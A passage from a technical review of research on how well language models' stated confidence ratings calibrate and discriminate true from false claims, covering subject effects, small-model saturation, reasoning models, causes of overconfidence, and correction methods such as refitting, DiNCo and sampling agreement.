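*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that discrimination, or how well the ratings ranked the answers, didn't depend systematically on the model's size or the subject's difficulty. It tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 to GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, on three sets of short questions of increasing specialisation. But the comparison uses the best method for each model and question set, including methods that draw several answers. This could hide a small model's weakness when it is simply asked for a number.

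### Subject and difficulty

Biographies had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) for all seven models in *Atomic Calibration*. However, a larger share of the biography claims were false, and ECE depends heavily on that share, so the result doesn't show that models are especially bad at rating claims about people.

For the three small models, the paper's appendix gives the average share of true claims per answer on two of the question sets. A model's average rating can be at most this share plus the whole-answer ECE, and it reaches that limit if the ratings are too high throughout.

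| Model | True claims, biographies | Highest possible average rating, biographies | True claims, WildHallucinations | Highest possible average rating, WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 0.73 | 66% | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 0.82 | 63% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50% | 0.91 | 70% | 0.79 |

With errors this large, it seems likely that the biography ratings were too high throughout. If so, none of the models rated its biography claims lower on average, even though the share that were true was 18 to 23 percentage points lower. Most of the difference in ECE would then come from the models not lowering their ratings for harder material.

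AUROC shows the effect of the subject better because it doesn't depend directly on the share of true claims. It was highest on WildHallucinations for all seven models, but only slightly for the two Mistral models. This may be because WildHallucinations mixes very familiar and very obscure subjects, which can raise a pooled AUROC without making it easier to find the false claim in a single answer.

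Wang and Zhang's results for GPT-5-mini show how misleading ECE can be when comparing subjects. These are the results when it gave one answer and one rating:

| Questions | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 96% | 0.010 | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA | 89% | 0.051 | 0.79 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 62% | 0.118 | 0.83 |

The model did best on CoQA and worst on HotpotQA by ECE, but the reverse was true by AUROC. The AUROC on CoQA is uncertain because only 22 of the 500 answers were wrong, but the low ECE there doesn't mean that the ratings were good for finding errors.

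A preregistered study of 11 models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that the models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is to be expected if ratings change less than accuracy as tasks get harder.

Ratings can still be informative on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave its chance of success on each. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. Its ratings predicted success with an AUROC of 0.714, so they were of some use for deciding which conjectures to try first.

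These studies don't show whether models are better at rating, say, medical claims than historical ones, because the subjects also differ in difficulty. A fair test would compare claims from different fields that the model gets right equally often.

### From the start of an answer to its end

*Atomic Calibration* also divided the claims in each answer into five equal parts, from first to last, and averaged the confidence in each part. Both P(True) and the 0–10 ratings fell from the start of the answer to the end. Sampling agreement was lowest in the middle and rose again towards the end.

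The models rated each claim in a separate call that didn't include the claim's position in the answer. The decline must therefore come from the claims themselves, not from a model copying its earlier ratings or from the length of the context. A biography often starts with well-known facts, such as Ada Lovelace's birth and her father, and gets to less familiar details later.

The paper suggests that sampling agreement rises at the end of answers because many of them close with similar general statements, such as that someone made a significant impact in their field. Self-ratings didn't rise there, possibly because these statements are vague or partly opinion, so a model often repeats them but is less likely to rate them as true.

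Lower ratings towards the end of an answer are helpful if later claims are more often false, but harmful if those claims are as accurate as earlier ones. Average confidence alone can't show which is true. The trend could also differ when the model adds tags as it writes and can see its earlier ratings.

### Small models that rate almost everything near 100

In the preregistered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 TriviaQA questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and the share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models.

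If a model rated a biography of 25 claims this way, about 23 of them would get at least 95. The ratings would set two claims apart but would hardly help the reader rank the other 23. In Cacioli's test, AUROC was 0.53 to 0.68. In the later paper, Gemma 3 4B's ratings were even more concentrated, with 97.7% near the top and an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first words of its reply had an AUROC of 0.701, so the stated ratings didn't capture all the available information.

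These models don't always give high ratings, though. Llama-3-8B-Instruct never rated an answer below 50 in Cacioli's test, but by the estimate above, its average rating for biography claims was at most 0.73 when it rated them one at a time from 0 to 10. Cacioli likewise attributes the high ratings to the combination of model, prompt and task. The test used one minimal prompt and always took the model's most probable output, which may have made the ratings more uniform.

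Cacioli also tried a list of ten labels, but this doesn't show whether labels would have helped. Five of the models got fewer than 5% of the questions right with that prompt, compared with 59% to 76% before. The prompt asked how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, although the model hadn't answered yet, so some models may have picked a label instead of answering the question.

Large models can have the same problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100 for confidence. Those ratings averaged about 98, but only 81% to 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely on the same test.

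### Reasoning models

Reasoning models seem to give better confidence ratings than ordinary models. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, using six sets of short questions. Every model had to reason about the question and then about its confidence before giving a rating. The reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons, or 27 of 30 without the six that contain the duplicated Qwen3 figures.

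Most of the gains in discrimination were small. On the two factual question sets, again excluding Qwen3, AUROC rose in all ten comparisons, but by less than 0.04 in eight of them. ECE fell by 0.01 to 0.10. The reasoning models weren't consistently more accurate on these questions, so the better ratings don't simply reflect better answers.

To find out which part of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning helps, Yoon and colleagues removed one component at a time and had the model answer and rate again.

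| Reasoning the model could use | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
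| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

They conclude that considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps matter most. This is convincing for calibration, since removing those parts made ECE about as bad as removing all the reasoning, but less convincing for discrimination. The edited versions seem to leave out the reasoning about confidence too, which would make the second row the right comparison. Removing the alternatives lowered AUROC by 0.03 on TriviaQA and raised it by 0.01 on NonambigQA relative to that row.

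The editing also kept only the steps that supported the final answer. If the model had considered London before settling on Paris as the place where Lovelace died, the edited text would mention only Paris. Higher confidence is a reasonable response to such one-sided text, so the test doesn't separate the effect of reconsidering from the effect of the evidence found along the way.

Removing the hedging phrases made calibration worse but discrimination better. Without them, the model rated almost every TriviaQA answer either 0.95 or 0.65, and the answers it rated 0.95 were generally right. Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference, which suggests that a prompt should ask the model to reconsider the claim itself, not just how sure it is.

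Ordinary models can learn to do this from examples in the prompt. Yoon and colleagues gave three such models three worked examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, and ECE and AUROC improved in all six combinations of model and question set. GLM-4 gained the most, with its AUROC on TriviaQA rising from 0.631 to 0.796. However, the models' baselines were lower in this test than in the main experiment. Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA rose from 0.658 to 0.696 with the examples, but it was 0.720 without them in the main experiment.

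The reasoning models' ratings generally improved as they reasoned, but forcing them to continue after they had finished didn't reliably help. Their advantage over ordinary models grew with model size, which may partly explain why the small reasoning models in Xia and colleagues' study had a higher calibration error than the ordinary ones.

### Newer models and what they have rated

Newer models don't always give better ratings. These results come from *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test. The last column shows the Brier score each model would get if it gave every answer the same rating, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

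| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a constant rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
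| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |

In both Claude series, each new version beat the constant rating by more than the one before. Sonnet 4.6 beat it by 0.069 despite being slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5, so the improvement came from its ratings. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Gemini's was due more to its higher accuracy and less to its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a constant rating, and its ECE was well above the 0.188 of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

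Two other studies of recent models resemble self-rating in long answers even less. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) collected yes-or-no judgments of confidence from 20 models on six benchmarks. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge claims in other texts. The newer models' verdicts agreed better with their stated confidence, though this agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy.

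A search of research papers found published accuracy results for only one 2026 model, DeepSeek Flash, at rating individual claims in a long answer. The table shows what it and other recent models rated.

| Model | What it rated | Study |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Claims in biographies, and short trivia answers | Meyer and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.2 | Claims from finished long answers (AUROC for gpt-oss-120b only) | Goren and colleagues |
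| Claude Sonnet 5 | Short trivia answers | Meyer and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | Whole answers, with one rating each | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Short answers on facts, logic and mathematics | Kale |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Multiple-choice answers | *ConfidenceBench* |

For Claude, the GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evidence on numerical ratings comes from questions with one rating per answer. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedging sentence by sentence, but they compared it with the model's own consistency rather than with the facts. Someone who wants to use one of these models to find errors in biographies would first have to check a sample of its rated claims.

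## Why do false claims get high ratings, and what corrects them?

In Meyer and colleagues' pilot, DeepSeek Flash ranked its biography claims well but still rated the five false ones 0.83 on average. Recent experiments suggest several possible reasons. A model may give high ratings to answers that resemble its own or to claims about subjects it has little information on. Its rating may also reflect its readiness to stand by an answer, or its internal signs of error may not affect the rating. Most of the experiments used questions with a single short answer.

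### Answers that look like the model's own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It puts each of the four options in turn either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message, then asks how confident the model is in that option, as P(True), a percentage or one of seven levels from "very low" to "very high".

All six open models gave higher ratings to answers presented as their own. The average difference was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for the verbal levels. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. But the difference varied greatly between models. With percentages, it was 0.35 for Qwen3-30B and less than 0.02 for Llama-3.1-70B.

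The paper therefore recommends presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. With percentage ratings, this lowered the ECE by 0.18 on average, but it also lowered the average rating by 0.18. Only one option in four is correct in this test, so almost anything that lowers the ratings will improve calibration. The researchers didn't measure AUROC, so it's unclear whether presenting the answer this way helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

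The experiment also doesn't quite test how models rate answers they have produced, because the prompt presented all four options as the model's own when it would have chosen only one. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer".

Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the same study, this training raised the ECE of the answers' token probabilities by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. But the confidence percentages that base models stated were also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.17 to 0.52.

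### Readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, in a new prompt, the model saw its answer and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

The ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness. With verbal labels, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the choice than for correctness, across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. With numerical ratings, the median gap was 0.20, leaving out one case where nearly every rating was 100. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, with a median gap of 0.02.

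One obvious objection is that if the model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below some level, its confidence will predict whether it answers well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered but was almost unrelated to correctness. It could reflect a real tendency to commit to an answer, or an error that affects both the rating and the choice, but in either case it doesn't help a reader find false claims.

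This could be a particular problem in long answers. A model that writes "She died in Paris in 1852" without a hedge has arguably already committed to the statement, so it might rate nearly everything it writes highly. Kumaran's experiments don't test this.

### Claims about unfamiliar subjects

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes that models tend to accept claims about subjects on which they have little information. In one example, GPT-4.1 was asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered two, but the correct answer is three. When asked separately about each number from one to ten, it gave each a confidence of at least 80%.

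To test the idea, the researchers generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions and added up Qwen3-8B's P(True) for the candidates, counting duplicates once. The total should be about 1 if the model has the right answer, and close to 0 if it doesn't and rates the candidates accordingly. Some questions the model got wrong had totals near 0, but on average the total was higher for questions it got wrong than for those it got right. They found the same pattern for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and for claims from biographies.

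### Signals that don't reach the number

A model's internal activity can predict whether its answers are right better than its stated confidence does. Cacioli trained a probe, a simple classifier, on Gemma 3 4B's internal activity to predict whether the model's answers were right. On 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the stated confidence. But the probe learned from 2,000 checked answers, so this doesn't show that a better prompt could get the same information from the model.

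Cacioli also summarises two other studies from 2026. Miao and Ungar found that the signals for correctness and stated confidence lie in unrelated directions in the model's activity. Zhao and colleagues identified circuits that raise the stated confidence of wrong answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* similarly concludes that stated confidence and token probabilities both lose information present inside the model.

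### Do the explanations conflict?

A model can be too ready to accept any claim and still prefer its own answers. In the MMLU experiment, the models were too accepting of answers supplied by the user, and even more accepting of answers that appeared to be their own. The ratings of the four options should have added up to 100%. Depending on the rating format, they totaled between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own.

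Kumaran's explanation is harder to reconcile with the idea of a lost signal. A better question might improve the stated number if it poorly reflects an internal estimate of correctness, but rewording may do little if the number accurately reflects the model's readiness to commit. Both explanations predict a low AUROC, so AUROC can't distinguish them. They may also overlap, since Kumaran also found that the signals for commitment and correctness were nearly unrelated inside the model.

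Of these explanations, only the acceptance of unfamiliar claims has been tested on claims from long answers. The others may still apply there, but a model's preference for its own answers can't fully explain the high ratings. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked models for numerical ratings of biography claims, they told the models only that the claim "was found in a passage about" the person, not who wrote the passage. The ratings still had an ECE of 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and 0.48 for Gemma 3 4B.

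### Refitting the ratings

If ratings are too high but in a useful order, one can refit them on checked claims, as Tian and colleagues did with verbal labels. The table shows this refitting for the earlier made-up example of 100 claims with only four different ratings.

| Original rating | Claims | True claims | Refitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 25 | 19 | 0.76 |
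| 0.80 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

Refitting reduces the ECE from 0.105 to 0 on these claims, but the AUROC stays at 0.72. The six false claims in the top row move from a rating of 0.95 to 0.90 but still share the highest rating with 54 true claims.

This holds for any strictly increasing function $g$, because

$$c_i>c_j \iff g(c_i)>g(c_j)$$

AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so refitting with $g$ can't change it.

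A refitted scale may not work on another subject. Almost 90% of Qwen2-7B's LongFact claims were true by the earlier estimates, but only about half of its biography claims were. A scale fitted to the LongFact ratings would probably leave the biography ratings far too high.

### Comparing a claim with its rivals

To improve the AUROC, a correction has to treat claims with the same rating differently. DiNCo, the method mentioned earlier for short answers, does this by checking whether the model would also accept competing claims. Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who developed it, also applied it to biographies, where it works as follows:

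1. Split the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, have the model write several rivals, which are similar statements that are meant to be false. For "Ada Lovelace died in Paris", the rivals might name London and Rome.
3. Have the model rate the claim and each rival in separate calls. If it rated them together, it could make the numbers add up to 1 by simple arithmetic.
4. Divide the claim's rating by the total.

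If the model rates Paris 0.9, London 0.8 and Rome 0.7, the new rating for Paris is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.8+0.7}=0.375$$

The same division lowers London to 0.33, so the method still ranks the false claim above the true one. But the low rating shows the reader that the model can't tell where Lovelace died. How far a rating of 0.9 falls depends on how the model rates the rival claims. If it had rated Paris 0.9 and the two rivals 0.05 each, the total would have been 1 and Paris would have stayed at 0.9.

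The full formula also allows for rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the claim. Write $f(c)$ for the model's rating of a claim $c$, $c_0$ for the claim in question and $C$ for the set of its rivals. The corrected rating is

$$f^*(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c\in C}f(c)\,u(c)\,v(c)\right)}$$

with the weights

$$u(c)=\frac{1}{\sum_{c'\in C}P(c'\text{ implies }c)}$$

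$$v(c)=\frac{P(c_0\text{ contradicts }c)+P(c\text{ contradicts }c_0)}{2}$$

A small separate model estimates these probabilities. If "She died in London" and "Her death was in London" are both rivals, each implies the other, so $u$ is about 0.5 for each and together they count as one. "She died in France" doesn't contradict her dying in Paris, so its $v$ is close to 0. The maximum in the formula stops the division from raising a rating. Without it, a claim rated 0.3 whose rivals all scored 0 would go up to 1.

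DiNCo then averages the corrected rating with sampling agreement, counting the original answer as one of the samples. If one of five new biographies also says that Lovelace died in Paris, the agreement is 2/6, and the final score is (0.375 + 0.333)/2, or about 0.35.

The table shows the results for biographies of 183 people when the models gave numerical ratings. Each agreement score used ten samples, while DiNCo used five samples and five rivals.

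| Model | Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Stated rating | 0.327 | 0.328 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rating corrected for rivals | 0.181 | 0.259 | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agreement | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B | DiNCo | 0.045 | 0.193 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Stated rating | 0.482 | 0.465 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Rating corrected for rivals | 0.090 | 0.208 | 0.744 |
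| Gemma 3 4B | Agreement | 0.197 | 0.233 | 0.787 |
| Gemma 3 4B | DiNCo | 0.120 | 0.188 | 0.808 |

Correcting for rivals greatly improved the calibration of both models. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, rose by almost 0.10 for Gemma but fell by more than 0.05 for Qwen3. DiNCo had the highest AUROC for both, but agreement alone came within about 0.02 of it. The table leaves out the average of agreement and the original rating, so it doesn't show how much correcting for rivals contributed to DiNCo's AUROC.

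On SimpleQA, the version of DiNCo that uses only the models' text was better calibrated than agreement alone but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1, its ECE was 0.161, compared with 0.220 for agreement, but its AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the ECEs were 0.079 and 0.170, and the AUROCs were 0.697 and 0.748. These results are for short questions, but they are a reason to be cautious about using DiNCo to find errors when a commercial model doesn't reveal token probabilities.

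The method also depends on the rivals getting sensible ratings. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B gave a P(True) of 0.49 to the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in *Chandni Chowk to China*. The rivals reduced this to 0.33. Half of their combined weight came from one rival with a P(True) of 1.00. Another rival with the same words, but without some stray asterisks, had a P(True) of only 0.07. If both had scored 0.07, the claim's rating would have been about 0.48.

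DiNCo takes a lot of computation for long answers. With 25 claims and five rivals for each, the model has to give 150 separate ratings and write the rivals and five more biographies.

### Agreement, alone and with self-ratings

On all three question sets in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, sampling agreement separated Llama-3-8B's true claims from its false ones better than the 0–10 self-rating did. Combining the two scores worked better still. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

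| Questions | Self-rating | Agreement | Product of the two | Weighted average | Weighted average with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.711 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| LongFact | 0.669 | 0.773 | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.804 |
| WildHallucinations | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.883 |

The last column uses a method that changes the weights according to how far the two scores differ. If $a$ is the agreement, $r$ the self-rating and $w$ the basic weight, the paper's formula simplifies to

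$$w\,a+(1-w)\,r-\gamma\,(a-r)^2$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant, such as 0.1. The method is therefore a weighted average minus a penalty for disagreement. With equal weights, a claim with an agreement of 0.15 and a self-rating of 0.9 has an average of 0.525, and the penalty lowers this to about 0.47.

The penalty adds only about 0.01 to the AUROC. The researchers also had to tune the weights on a separate set of checked claims. Multiplying the two scores needs no tuning and gives most of the improvement in AUROC, although its ECE on LongFact was 13.4%, compared with 8.5% for agreement alone.

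Combining two kinds of self-rating, such as the 0–10 rating and P(True), didn't help in the same way. The two are more correlated with each other than with agreement, so they are probably wrong about many of the same claims. Agreement and self-ratings can correct each other, for example on the vague closing remarks that biographies often repeat.

Agreement's advantage over self-rating shrinks in larger models, at least outside biographies. On LongFact, agreement had an AUROC of 0.819 for Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.626 for self-rating. For Qwen2-72B, the two were almost equal, at 0.766 and 0.771. Llama-3-70B's self-ratings also did slightly better than agreement on LongFact and WildHallucinations. On biographies, agreement was still ahead by 0.09 to 0.12 for the largest model in each family.

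Bouchard and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, by measuring how well each claim agreed with ten extra answers to the same question. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on their science and geography questions, better than the models' stated confidence. When they kept only the half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's biography claims with the most agreement, the share that passed the fact-check rose from 72% to about 90%.

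About one claim in ten still failed the check despite high agreement. Some of these may be errors by the judge, but a model can also repeat the same false claim in every sample. If 18 of 20 new biographies of Lovelace also said she had four children, the claim would have an agreement of 0.90.

More samples don't solve this problem. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no improvement beyond five samples, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin found almost no improvement from 10 to 100 samples for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. Cacioli's results suggest one reason. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and got 36.5% of them wrong every time. For those questions, more samples would rarely have added a correct answer to contradict the wrong ones, although the wrong answers may not have matched each other.

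Comparing a claim with its rivals doesn't help here either. A model with a firm misconception will rate the false claim high and its rivals low, so the division will barely change the rating. Both methods are better at finding claims the model is unsure about than false claims it makes consistently.

### How much training adds

Training can make a small model's confidence tags much more informative than prompting alone does. Zhang and colleagues rewarded Llama-3-8B for ratings that matched a fact-check and penalized confident mistakes steeply. Their penalty for rating a false sentence 0.9 is about two and a half times the penalty for rating it 0.6. On the fixed text from WildHallucinations discussed earlier, the tags' rank correlation with truth was 0.09 for the untrained model and 0.57 or 0.60 after training, depending on the method. The tag format is therefore not what limits an untrained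 model. But a better prompt might not achieve the same gain, because training on fact-checked text can also teach the model which kinds of statements tend to be false. Cacioli had some success with short answers by training Gemma 3 4B on its own success rate over ten attempts at each question. This raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774, while training with the same confidence values in random order gave 0.501. However, the trained model rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The version Cacioli had planned in advance failed because it left out the questions the model usually got wrong, and so contained almost no examples of low confidence.
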